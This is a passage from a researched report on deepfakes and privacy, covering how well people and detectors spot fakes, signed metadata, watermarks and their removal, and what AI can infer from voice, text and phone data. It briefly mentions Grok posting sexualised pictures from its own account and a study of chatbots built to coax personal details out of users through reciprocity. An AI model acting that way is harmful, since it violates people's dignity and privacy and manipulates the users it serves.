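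Volunteers did worse on fakes made from a photograph, which is probably how someone would fake a private person. In DF26, three generators animated the first frame of a real video, and volunteers caught 122 of the resulting 348 clips, or 35%. They also called 24% of the real clips fake, so they were only 11 percentage points more likely to suspect a fake than a real video. Sound might have helped, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that fakes combining video, audio and text seem easier to detect than audio or text alone.

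*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest study of voices, tested 1,768 players of an online listening game on fakes from 138 voice systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. They correctly identified 64.1% of the real recordings as real. The players chose to take part and learned the right answer after each clip, so they may do better than the average person answering a phone.

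Listeners did much worse in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). The researchers cloned 40 voices with a commercial tool, using about four minutes of speech from each person, and edited out audible faults. Fifty listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 50 people also heard generic AI voices that weren't copies of anyone. They judged 70% of the clones, 72% of the real voices and 39% of the generic voices to be human.

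### Recognising a person is a different task

A daughter who answers the phone usually wonders whether the caller is her mother, not whether the voice is AI-made. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested separately how well people can judge each of these, using voice clones of 220 people.

One group of 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Another group of 304 heard two clips and judged whether they came from the same person, without knowing that AI was involved. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the median listener said "same person" only 11% of the time,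 so listeners weren't just giving that answer for every pair.

The 80% figure is therefore the better guide to an unexpected call, and the 61% figure to a call where the listener is already suspicious. But the speakers were strangers, and the listeners compared the clone with a clip they had just heard rather than with years of memories.

Evidence is mixed on whether knowing the speaker helps people detect a cloned voice. For *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (2025), López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues played interviews with Spanish celebrities, half of them cloned, to 28 listeners. Accuracy was 76.7% for voices the listeners knew and 73.9% for the others. That difference isn't statistically significant, although such a small study could easily miss a modest benefit. The paper also cites a survey in which accuracy was about 50% for unfamiliar voices and 80% for familiar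 ones. By contrast, in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026), listeners heard a clone of a professor they knew and identified it correctly only 37% of the time.

Kramer and colleagues estimate that people who knew a celebrity's face very well recognised 79% of its real photographs as real, compared with 59% for people who hardly knew it. They were no better at spotting the fakes, and probably slightly worse (29% against 34%). A likely reason is that a good fake also matches what they remember. Showing people two genuine photographs beside the one being judged raised the share of fakes caught from 32% to 56%, but also made them doubt more of the real photographs.

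None of these experiments tested whether frightened parents can recognize a clone of their own child's voice over the phone. Gohsen and colleagues came closest to testing distraction, by giving 30 people a simple memory task while they listened to cloned newsreaders. The task did not generally reduce accuracy, but it doesn't reproduce the stress of a ransom demand.

### Practice and confidence

Training helps a little. Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65% across experiments that tried to improve performance with methods such as feedback, help from AI or exaggerating the flaws in a fake. A newer review of deepfake faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), puts the average at 62%. In the listening game, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15, though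 part of that gain could come from weaker players giving up early. What people learn may also go out of date, because a new generator may not make the same mistakes.

Whether people should trust their confidence when judging if a recording is real seems to depend on whether they are judging a face or a voice. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 people judged faces and voices and rated their confidence each time. They got 65.5% of the faces and 54.0% of the voices right. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones a little better than chance for faces (an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance) and slightly worse than chance for voices (0.48).

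The Spanish listeners were more accurate when they felt sure. The recordings may explain the difference. Ivory and colleagues reused the short, cleaned-up sentences from Lavan and colleagues' study, whereas the Spanish test included interviews, where a clone has to imitate hesitations and unfinished words. Confidence can be informative if a fake has audible faults, but hearing no faults is weak evidence that a voice is real, even when the listener feels sure.

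### How automatic detectors work

Early detectors looked for particular mistakes, such as unnatural blinking or a face whose colour didn't match the background. Most current detectors are neural networks that learn the differences between real and fake files from large labelled collections, then score each new file.

A neural network can detect fakes using clues that people don't notice. Image generators often leave faint regular patterns in the finest detail of a picture, according to *Detecting anti-forensic deepfakes with identity-aware multi-branch networks*. Video detectors also compare frames to find features that flicker or drift. *Deepfake defense* lists mismatches between the face and the voice as another clue.

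The clues a detector learns often come from one way of making fakes. A detector trained on face swaps may learn to find the edge where software blended the new face into the frame. A fully generated video has no such edge, so the detector may classify it as real.

Compression causes a different problem by discarding the fine detail that contains many of the clues. JPEG compression describes each small block of a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result. If a generator's trace has a strength of 3 and the step is 20, the result is 0.15, which rounds to 0 and erases the trace. Messaging apps and social networks usually compress files again. In the 2019 study that introduced FaceForensics++, a widely used collection of face manipulations, the best detector was right about 99% of the time on uncompressed video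 but only 81% on heavily compressed video.

Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes and real files that circulated in 2024. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, gathered from social media and from people who had submitted suspicious files to a detection service. The AUC of freely available detectors, a measure of how well they separate fakes from real files, was 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on earlier benchmarks. A fall of that size takes a nearly perfect detector to about the level of guessing. Commercial detectors and detectors that the researchers trained further on the new material did better, but neither group matched human forensic analysts.

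The later DF26 benchmark shows a similar fall under controlled conditions. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, without adapting them. Four of the nine are shown here:

| Detector | AUC on older kinds of fakes | AUC on DF26 |
|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| PwTF-DVD | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| GenD-PE | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Effort | 0.79 | 0.44 |

An AUC below 0.5 means a detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real videos. On clips from xAI's Grok Imagine, the detector Effort had an AUC of 0.14, so reversing its scores would have given better results than trusting them.

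New training data can partly fix this. Retraining GenD-PE on clips from a single new generator raised its AUC on Grok clips from 0.67 to 0.97, although the training data included no Grok clips. But the detector did not improve on Kling clips, and retraining it on a different generator made its average result worse. A developer can't easily tell in advance which fakes a retrained detector will miss.

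Software and people also miss different fakes. Volunteers caught only a quarter of the clips that the LTX 2.3 generator made from photographs, and they wrongly called about the same share of real clips fake. Three detectors did comparatively well on the same clips, with AUCs around 0.8. In the listening game, a detector was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than the players. That result is less impressive because most of the fakes came from public research collections and the detector's training included public data. One of the researchers, Müller, also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning and deepfake detection.

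A detector's score is hard to use as proof that a particular file is real or fake. The score depends on whether the detector was trained on similar fakes and how many times the file has been compressed. When almost all the files a person checks are genuine, even a small error rate can make most of the alarms false, as with tests for rare traits.

### Signed metadata

Provenance marking avoids guessing by recording how a file was made. The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group founded in 2021 whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The public name for these records is Content Credentials, and they work like this:

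1. A camera or program writes a record with the file, such as the device used, the time, the edits or the fact that AI generated the picture.
2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key. A certificate links that key to a company or device.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key.

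If both checks succeed, the file hasn't changed since the signing, and the record came from whoever controlled the key. The record can still be misleading. A camera will sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake, because it did take that photograph. In 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture the camera hadn't taken.

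Most ordinary sharing removes the metadata that records where a picture or video came from. A screenshot is a new file without the old metadata, and many apps delete metadata when users upload a picture. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video containing Content Credentials, a form of this metadata, to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and it put the notice in the description.

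### Hidden watermarks

A hidden watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive when metadata does not. In one simple scheme, the software has a secret list of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, and shifts the brightness of each pixel slightly up or down accordingly. To check a picture, it multiplies each pixel's difference from average brightness by the matching number in the list and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative results mostly cancel. In a marked one, the small shifts all add in the same direction:

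expected total from the watermark = s × n

typical random total = σ × √n

Here n is the number of pixels, s the size of the shift and σ the normal variation in brightness. With 10,000 pixels, a shift of 1 and a variation of 20, the watermark contributes 10,000, five times the typical random total of 2,000. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its size reduces these totals to 2,500 and 1,000, so the watermark's contribution is only two and a half times the random total and harder to distinguish from chance.

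SynthID, which Google introduced in 2023, uses two neural networks to watermark images. One adds the watermark, and the other learns to find it even after changes such as cropping, filters and compression. Google also has versions for sound, video and text. Finding the watermark is good evidence that a tool using SynthID made or edited at least part of the file. It doesn't show that the people in the picture are fake, since someone may have used a Google tool to remove a stranger from the background of a real family photo.

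Watermarks can also fail. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a program that removes hidden watermarks from images without knowing how they were added. It succeeded more than half the time across the schemes they tested. Using a different generator is usually a simpler way to avoid a watermark. In the first public code for Stable Diffusion, users could turn off the watermark by deleting a line.

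By late 2025, Google had put SynthID in more than 20 billion pieces of content and let users of its Gemini app check pictures for it. Google's Pixel 10 phones attached Content Credentials to every photo taken with their camera app, and several camera makers offered signing on some models. OpenAI and Adobe added credentials to AI-generated pictures. Some laws now require AI companies to mark their output, but most existing photos have no mark, and neither do fakes from many downloadable AI models. A missing mark therefore doesn't show whether a file is real or fake.

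### When real recordings look fake

In 2019, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described what they called the liar's dividend. As people learn how convincing fakes can be, someone caught on a real recording can more plausibly claim it is fake, without making a deepfake or even proving that one exists.

Political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can win back support by falsely dismissing a real scandal as misinformation. In their survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants read about a scandal or watched it on video, and some then read the politician's denial. The denial won back some support among those who had read about the scandal, but not among those who had watched the video. The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, so false denials of video may be more effective now.

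Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real political videos but no better at spotting fakes. In the listening game, players recognised 72.7% of real recordings in 2021 but only 64.1% in the newer study, while their success with fakes barely changed. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of real speech. However, the two studies used different recordings, so some of the drop may have occurred because the real clips in the newer study sounded odder.

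Lavan and colleagues accidentally provided cleaner evidence. Their first two groups of listeners heard the same 40 real voices, mixed with different fakes. Listeners who also heard generic AI voices judged 81% of the real voices to be human, but those who also heard convincing clones judged only 62% to be human. Hearing good fakes apparently made people doubt the real recordings.

A private person may claim that a recording is fake or be accused of faking one. In 2021, a Pennsylvania prosecutor accused a mother of using deepfakes to harass her daughter's cheerleading rivals. The alleged deepfakes included a video of a girl vaping, which the girl said was fake. Experts who viewed the published clip doubted that it was a deepfake, and prosecutors later abandoned that claim. By then, news organisations around the world had reported that the woman had made a deepfake. A court later convicted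 her of harassment over anonymous messages, and the conviction did not depend on the video being fake.

### What a private person can prove

The most useful evidence is often outside the recording itself. In a custody case a British lawyer described in 2020, a mother produced a recording in which the father seemed to threaten her. The father's side obtained the original file, and its metadata showed that someone had edited it. In the Maryland case involving the principal's cloned voice, experts found traces of AI in the clip, but account records helped the police connect it to the athletic director.

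It is easier to show that a recording is real if the original file is still on the device that made it. Other people's recordings of the same event, or messages sent at the time, can also help. A copy that has passed through several chats is weaker evidence, because each app may have removed the metadata and compressed away the traces an analyst would look for.

Proving that a recording is fake can be harder, since the person shown usually has only a copy, while the maker has the original. In nudification cases, the clothed photograph behind the fake usually shows the same face, pose and background, which is strong evidence that the nude version is fabricated. A cloned voice saying new words has no such original. The grandmother in the birthday video could show that she was elsewhere during the supposed conversation, but only if the recording implies a time and place.

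Proving that a video is fake may not undo its effect on viewers. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some viewers received an explicit warning that the video was fake, but the confession still influenced their judgement of the person's guilt, even when they believed the warning.

A fake sexual image can do harm even when everyone knows it is fake. Grok posted its sexualised pictures on X from its own account, so viewers didn't need a detector to know that AI had made them. A girl can prove that a nude of her is fake by showing her classmates the yearbook photo it was made from, but they have still seen the nude, and some may have saved it.

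## Why people do not foresee these risks

A girl who sat for a yearbook photo in 2015 had no reason to worry about nudification, because no app for it existed. The photo showed nothing private and her school chose to publish it, so more caution on her part would have changed little. If somebody misused it years later, she might never find out.

### Old recordings, new software

People who share a photo can weigh only the uses they know about. In 2019, The New York Times described a mother who had joined the photo-sharing site Flickr in 2005 and posted pictures of her young children. Researchers at the University of Washington later included the pictures in MegaFace, a collection showing nearly 700,000 people. Companies downloaded the collection to develop face recognition. In 2005, face recognition worked poorly on snapshots, so even a well-informed parent would have seen little danger.

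Voice recordings have the same problem. A stranger could do little with a short voicemail greeting from 2015 until voice-cloning systems such as VALL-E appeared in 2023. Tom Bäckström, a professor of speech technology at Aalto University in Finland, warns in the Nautilus article *Your Voice Gives Away Valuable Personal Information* that stored recordings could one day be used against the people who made them.

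Parents in 2005 could have guessed that technology would improve, but they couldn't have known from that which pictures to avoid sharing. Sharing none would have meant giving up something most families enjoy.

### What people know about their own voices

People cannot tell from a recording itself what software can extract from it. *Personal information inference from voice recordings* (Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on whether they know this from other sources. In June 2020, the researchers surveyed 683 people in the United Kingdom aged 18 to 69, a sample that matched the population by age and sex. They excluded another 594 people who had signed up, mostly for failing attention checks or not finishing.

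Participants watched a video of less than two minutes explaining that companies can analyse how a person speaks to infer eight kinds of information: geographical origin, gender and age, moods and emotions, sleepiness, drunkenness, personality, physical health and mental health. They then rated how aware they had already been of each possibility. On average across the eight, 50.0% answered "not at all" and 17.6% "slightly". Some 42.5% said they had never consciously thought about such inferences before, and 28.4% said they rarely had.

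Awareness varied with the kind of information. Almost half (48.2%) had been at least somewhat aware that software could infer gender and age, but only 18.7% said the same of health. These are the average scores for the 349 participants in one of the survey's two groups, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very):

| Kind of inference | Awareness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Origin, gender and age | 2.47 | 2.62 |
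| Mood, sleepiness and drunkenness | 2.08 | 3.18 |
| Health and personality | 1.60 | 3.55 |

People were least aware of the inferences that worried them most. One likely reason is that everyone guesses a caller's age or mood from their voice, so it seems plausible that software can too, but few people have diagnosed an illness that way. Even among the 120 participants with a lot of professional experience in computer science, about 49% of answers were "not at all" or "slightly" aware.

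The study's main weakness is that participants answered the awareness questions after watching the video. They had to recall what they had known before it, and some may have claimed knowledge they didn't have. The video also presented all eight inferences as ones companies can make. Some participants didn't believe this, which Kröger and colleagues count as a misconception. But software is still poor at inferring emotion and personality, so the doubters were partly right.

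Other reasons for not worrying were weaker. Some people said they had nothing to hide, and one reasoned that the companies "will never meet me". Others felt safe because they didn't own a smart speaker, although phones and laptops record voices too.

People also struggle to judge what AI can infer from a piece of writing. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 American adults read short invented comments, each of which let an AI model infer one fact about the writer, such as age, birthplace or job. Participants rated how likely AI was to infer each of eight facts. In 48% of cases they recognised the one it could infer, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best with location (67%) and worst with occupation (21%). In one comment, the writer said that since turning 30, "folks respected me driving them around more", which suggested that the writer was a taxi driver.

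Participants then learned what the AI had inferred and tried to rewrite the comment to prevent that inference. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. One person, trying to hide a writer's education, deleted "career-wise" but left in "MBA". So people can fail to find the revealing detail even when they know what it reveals.

### Pictures that other people post

People often don't decide whether recordings of them go online. In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, about four in five parents who used social media said they had posted something about their children there. The Children's Commissioner for England estimated in 2018 that parents post an average of 1,300 photos and videos of a child by the time the child turns 13. A three-year-old can't foresee the risks, and the parent is usually thinking of the grandparents who will enjoy the picture.

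Adults have the same problem with friends, employers and passers-by. Kröger and colleagues point out that somebody can record a phone conversation and pass it on, or own a device that picks up visitors' voices. The person who decides to record benefits, but the recording may harm someone else. Informing the person recording about that harm helps only if they also care about it.

### Details that add up

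A single detail can be harmless because thousands of people share it, but a few together may fit only one person. Suppose a city has a million residents, and a forum user mentions a job that one in 100 people has, a district where one in 50 lives and a hobby that one in 200 pursues. If the three are unrelated, the expected number of residents who fit all of them is

1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/200 = 1

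Personal details are often related to each other, so combining them leaves more candidates than if they were independent. Even so, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that the combination of postcode, sex and date of birth was unique for 87% of Americans, while a later reanalysis by Philippe Golle put the figure at 63%. Few people would guess either figure from looking at the three items separately.

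AI can now combine much messier material. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026), 465 American adults installed a research app on their phones and let it read their contacts, calendar, location and ten photos. Freely available AI models then made five inferences about each person. Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. In one case, a model correctly inferred a participant's attention disorder and the drug they took for it. Another inference was based on a calendar entry that paired a name with the word "ultrasound".

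Some of the inferences, such as owning a home in a suburb on a "moderate to high income", were so general that many people would have accepted them. But the app had far less data than a large company would. Nearly a quarter of the inferences concerned the participant "or someone close to them", so people who had never installed the app lost some privacy too.

Personal information also accumulates across chatbot conversations. In Seki's study, ChatGPT wrote personality profiles of 15 users, including seven for whom it found no explicit statement about their personality. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined the notes that ChatGPT stores about its users between conversations. In its dataset, 28% of the notes contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information.

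### Uses that leave no trace

People learn to avoid many dangers by getting hurt. Someone who types a bank password into a fake website sees the money disappear and is more careful afterwards. But when a stranger looks people up by their faces, they see no sign of it, so years of posting without apparent trouble can feel like proof that posting is safe.

It is very weak proof. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody has run a face search on you, and that people find out about one such search in 20. If you have never heard of one, the chance that it happened is still

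(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49

So hearing nothing should lower your estimate by only about one percentage point. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever most searches go unnoticed.

### What people believe about chatbots and deepfakes

Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom don't know what happens to their conversations. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least weekly in mid-2024. More than half (53.8%) didn't know that companies could use their data to improve a model, and another 10.5% believed companies didn't. Most (76.5%) weren't sure whether they could opt out.

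DuckDuckGo's *Survey* found a similar gap two years later. Of 1,944 American adults questioned in June 2026, 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and only 25% knew that courts or police can demand chat records. DuckDuckGo sells a private alternative to the big chatbots, so it benefits from alarming results, but its figure on training is close to the British one. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so they can't show whether awareness has changed.

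Privacy policies also change. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of company policies, Anthropic used conversations with its chatbot Claude for training only if users opted in, until it announced in August 2025 that it would switch to an opt-out system. A user who read the policy that spring and didn't check it again would have had outdated information by the autumn.

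Few people read such policies before choosing a product. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, interviewed 21 Americans who used generative AI. For 14 of them, popularity was a main reason for choosing a tool, and ten of those took it as a sign of better protection. One explained that with a product as big as ChatGPT, "everybody else will have a problem, too". A large company does have more to lose from a scandal, but users can't tell from a product's popularity whether the company trains on their chats.

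More people now know the word "deepfake". In 2023, Pew found that 42% of American adults could pick out the correct definition. By early 2025, only 22% of the British and American consumers surveyed by iProov, which sells identity checks, had never heard of deepfakes. About 90% of people in a 2024 survey by Britain's Alan Turing Institute were concerned about them. These figures don't show whether people know that someone can make a deepfake of them from one ordinary photograph. People who associate deepfakes with presidents and film stars can be very concerned about them and still see no personal risk in a holiday picture.

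### Norms, consent and delayed costs

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why a new use of an old picture feels like a violation even when the picture was public. According to the theory, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and a flow of information respects privacy if it fits those norms. Nissenbaum describes each flow by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a parent might share a video of a child's birthday with friends and relatives for their enjoyment. If someone later runs a face search on the video, the recipient and the terms change, even though the video is the same.

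The theory also shows why these risks are hard to foresee. People judge a flow of information by the setting they are in, and nothing at a birthday party would make them think of a face search. The theory is less helpful where norms haven't settled. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) applied it to conversations with chatbots, which 82% of respondents considered sensitive. Respondents objected to companies sharing the conversations almost regardless of the content, the recipient or the purpose, and cared mostly about consent and anonymity. This suggests that people don't give equal weight to all five parts of a flow, one of which is the recipient.

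In a 2013 article, Solove argued that asking for consent, the usual remedy, can't adequately protect people's privacy. Even a fully rational person would have too many companies to deal with. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading the privacy policy of every website an average American visited would take about 200 hours a year. Even someone who read them all couldn't foresee many of the harms, because these often depend on what somebody later combines the data with, which the company asking for consent may not know either. Consent also covers only the person who clicks "agree", not other people who appear in their photos.

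Lawmakers who forbid a use of personal data outright also take the choice away from people who understand that use and want it. Solove called this a dilemma for that reason, and didn't conclude that consent is worthless. The case for letting people choose is stronger for a chatbot setting they can change at any time than for a face database they have never heard of.

The economist Alessandro Acquisti added an explanation based on time. In a 2004 paper, Acquisti borrowed a model from behavioural economics in which people give extra weight to the present. Applied to a parent deciding whether to post a video, the model predicts that the parent will do so if

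b > β × δᵗ × p × c

Here b is the pleasure of posting now, c is the size of a possible harm, p is its probability, and t is the number of years until it happens. The factor δ is the ordinary discount for each year of waiting, and β is an extra discount on everything in the future.

Suppose the pleasure of posting a video is worth 1, and posting it carries a 2% chance of a harm of 100 in ten years. With δ at 0.95, the expected harm is 0.95¹⁰ × 0.02 × 100, or about 1.2, which is more than the pleasure. A parent deciding today whether to post a video next week would decline, because β reduces the pleasure and the harm equally. At the party itself, the pleasure is immediate, so β reduces only the harm. If β is 0.7, the harm counts as 0.84, which is less than the pleasure, and the parent posts the video.

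This assumes that the parent knows p. In a 2015 review, Acquisti, Laura Brandimarte and George Loewenstein stressed that people are often unsure of the consequences of sharing, and even of their own preferences, so they take cues from their surroundings. A parent who has never heard of face search in effect sets p to zero, so being more patient would not change the decision.

### The privacy paradox

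People say they care about privacy and then give their data away. Researchers call this the privacy paradox and disagree about what it means.

One side holds that behaviour shows what people really value, since anyone can claim to care in a survey. Patricia Norberg and colleagues (2007) asked students which personal details they would give a company. When a market researcher asked for the same details some weeks later, the students disclosed far more than they had said they would. Susan Athey and colleagues (2017) found that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology became much more willing to give their friends' email addresses when offered a free pizza.

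Ignorance is only part of the explanation. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a study of chatbots in group chats in which even people who understood well what the bots could read usually kept using them because they were useful. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), the participants, who had used chatbots for mental health support, often advised others to read privacy policies but rarely did so themselves.

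Solove replied in 2021 that there is no paradox. Surveys measure how much people value privacy in general, while a purchase or a post shows how they judged one risk on one occasion. Accepting a shop's loyalty card doesn't show how much someone values privacy, just as driving to work doesn't show that they place little value on their life.

Experiments support Solove by showing that people's privacy choices depend heavily on how the options are presented. In a 2013 study, Acquisti, Leslie John and Loewenstein gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept purchases anonymous or a $12 card that recorded them, then offered to swap it for the other card. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52% kept it. Of those who started with the $12 card, only 10% gave up $2 for anonymity. Both groups faced the same trade, so neither percentage can be a true measure of how much people value privacy.

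A chatbot's manner can also change how much people disclose. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots designed to extract personal details. The most effective ones used reciprocity, the tendency to open up to someone who does the same, and users were less aware of the privacy risk when talking to them. Many people do protect themselves when it is easy. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users, and only about a quarter of users agreed, according to estimates by the analytics company Flurry.

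Solove's argument is stronger for the risks in this report. If a parent doesn't know about face search or voice cloning, posting a video doesn't show that they accept those risks. The opposing argument is more convincing for risks that people understand, because they may think the product is worth the risk.

### Risks that people overestimate

People worry a good deal about AI and privacy, but often about the wrong thing. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February. About seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expected it to become more secure.

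The best-known example is the belief that phones secretly listen to conversations to choose adverts. In a 2019 survey by Consumer Reports, 43% of American smartphone owners believed that their phone recorded them without permission. Researchers at Northeastern University had tested the idea a year earlier by running more than 17,000 Android apps and watching what they sent. They found no app secretly turning on the microphone and sending the audio, although a few sent recordings of the screen. The test could have missed some listening, because a program operated the phones instead of a person, and the researchers wouldn't have noticed an app that turned speech into text before sending it.

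The suspicion that devices listen to people's conversations to target adverts got new support in 2023 and 2024, when the news site 404 Media reported that the American company Cox Media Group had advertised a service called "Active Listening" to marketers. The company later denied listening to any conversations. Voice assistants sometimes record by accident when they mishear their wake word, so the belief has some basis. But the data advertisers already have on people's searches, locations and purchases can usually explain a suspicious advert.

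The belief probably survives because adverts are one of the few visible results of data collection. Young people quoted in *Convenience vs. Control* (2026) had noticed adverts related to things they had said to a voice assistant, and took them as evidence that companies had passed on their conversations. They had probably forgotten the hundreds of adverts that were unrelated to anything they had said.

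Some participants in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) worried that their intimate disclosures to chatbots would surface in other people's chats. Models can memorise training text, but they are unlikely to memorise any one person's conversation. In 2025, however, some conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by link appeared in Google's search results. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found that some users thought a chatbot's memories of them were fed directly into the model's training. Memory and training are separate functions, so a person who switches off memory to avoid training may leave training switched on.

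In a study by Wang and colleagues, participants missed about half of the facts that AI could infer from a comment. They also often expected AI to infer facts that the comment didn't reveal, and in some cases more than half of them did so. The researchers had told them that AI could infer something, which probably encouraged guessing.

Nobody knows how common cloned-voice scams are, so it is unclear whether people also overestimate their frequency. But even someone who expects too many of these calls can be too sure of recognising one.

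### Which warnings make a difference

Information does change what people say they will do. Kröger and colleagues asked 349 of their participants how interested they were in using a voice assistant, before and after the video. Average interest fell from 2.47 to 2.11 on the five-point scale. Among the 151 who were at least somewhat interested at the start, it fell from 3.97 to 3.20.

The second drop is probably inflated because the researchers selected those 151 people for their high first answers, and people who give a high answer once tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, even if nothing happens in between. A comparison with the other 334 participants, who answered only after the video, avoids this problem. This comparison also showed lower interest after the video, but the effect was very small.

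Radway and colleagues made the demonstration more personal by showing people what AI had inferred from their own phones. Afterwards, participants were less comfortable giving a social media company access to their data. Comfort fell most for photos and least for contacts, which people had already been reluctant to share. At the end, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they wouldn't. Thirteen people said they were now more comfortable sharing.

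Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences about them, but with only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Some who saw false claims about themselves worried about who might act on those claims. An inaccurate demonstration may therefore be as effective a warning as an accurate one, though for a different reason.

Both studies measured intentions within minutes, and Radway and colleagues had no comparison group. Participants may also have said what they thought privacy researchers wanted to hear. The best evidence on behaviour comes from an older and much smaller study. In 2015, Hazim Almuhimedi and colleagues sent 23 Android users messages about data shared with apps, such as "Your location has been shared 5,398 times". The messages led 95% of them to review their permissions, and 58% of them restricted at least one.

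| Test | People | Result | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video about voice analysis (Kröger and colleagues) | 349 | Interest in voice assistants fell from 2.47 to 2.11 out of 5 | Minutes later |
| AI inferences from people's own phones (Radway and colleagues) | 465 | 52% said they would change how they grant permissions | Minutes later |
| Messages counting how often apps used data (Almuhimedi and colleagues) | 23 | 58% restricted at least one permission | During a study lasting a few weeks |

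Unlike a general warning, Almuhimedi's messages arrived while the sharing was going on, and the user could stop it with a few taps. Similarly, Radway and colleagues want phones to explain, when an app asks for photos, what the app could infer from them. A label in an app store would probably help less, since most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed had chosen their AI tools by popularity.

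No phone setting can warn parents about pictures that are already public. In 2023, the German phone company Deutsche Telekom tried to warn them with a film called *A Message from Ella*. It used AI to turn photographs of a nine-year-old into a talking adult, who told her startled parents in a cinema what strangers could do with the pictures they had posted. Many people watched the film online, but the number of views doesn't show whether any parents who saw it posted less.

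## What people can do to protect themselves

Posting fewer photos and recordings gives only limited protection against fakes of a person's face or voice. One clear photograph is enough for a fake, so a parent who cuts a child's public photos from 200 to 20 still leaves 20 that a stranger could use. Posting less text helps more, because clues to the writer's identity accumulate across posts. Lermen and colleagues found that Reddit users who posted less were harder to identify.

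Limiting who can see pictures and videos usually helps more than posting fewer of them. If only 40 friends and relatives can open a family's birthday video, crawlers can't download it and strangers can't use it to copy a grandmother's voice. Changing the setting takes a minute. However, it doesn't protect against people who still have access, and teenagers who make sexual fakes often know the person shown.

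Neither precaution covers pictures that other people post. Some people also lose more than others by holding back. A grandparent may not miss a public profile, but a musician who depends on strangers finding her would lose work. The advice to post less is based mostly on how the tools work, since there is little research on whether people who do so are harmed less.

### Leaving a face search engine

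People can ask PimEyes to hide results that show their face. The request is free, but they have to send a photo and a copy of an identity document with most details blacked out. In 2022, the software engineer Cher Scarlett asked PimEyes to remove explicit pictures of her, and the company confirmed that it had. When The New York Times searched for her face a month later, with her permission, it got more than 100 results, including explicit ones. The owner explained that a request hides only pictures that closely match the submitted photo at that time, so people have to repeat the request with several photos.

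Clearview accepts deletion requests from residents of some American states, such as California. Neither company can delete the web page where it found a picture, so other search engines can still find the picture there. Someone with a stalker may still find repeated requests worthwhile because they stop the easiest search. Asking the website itself to remove the picture is slower, but once it is removed, no more crawlers can copy it from there.

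### Checking who is calling

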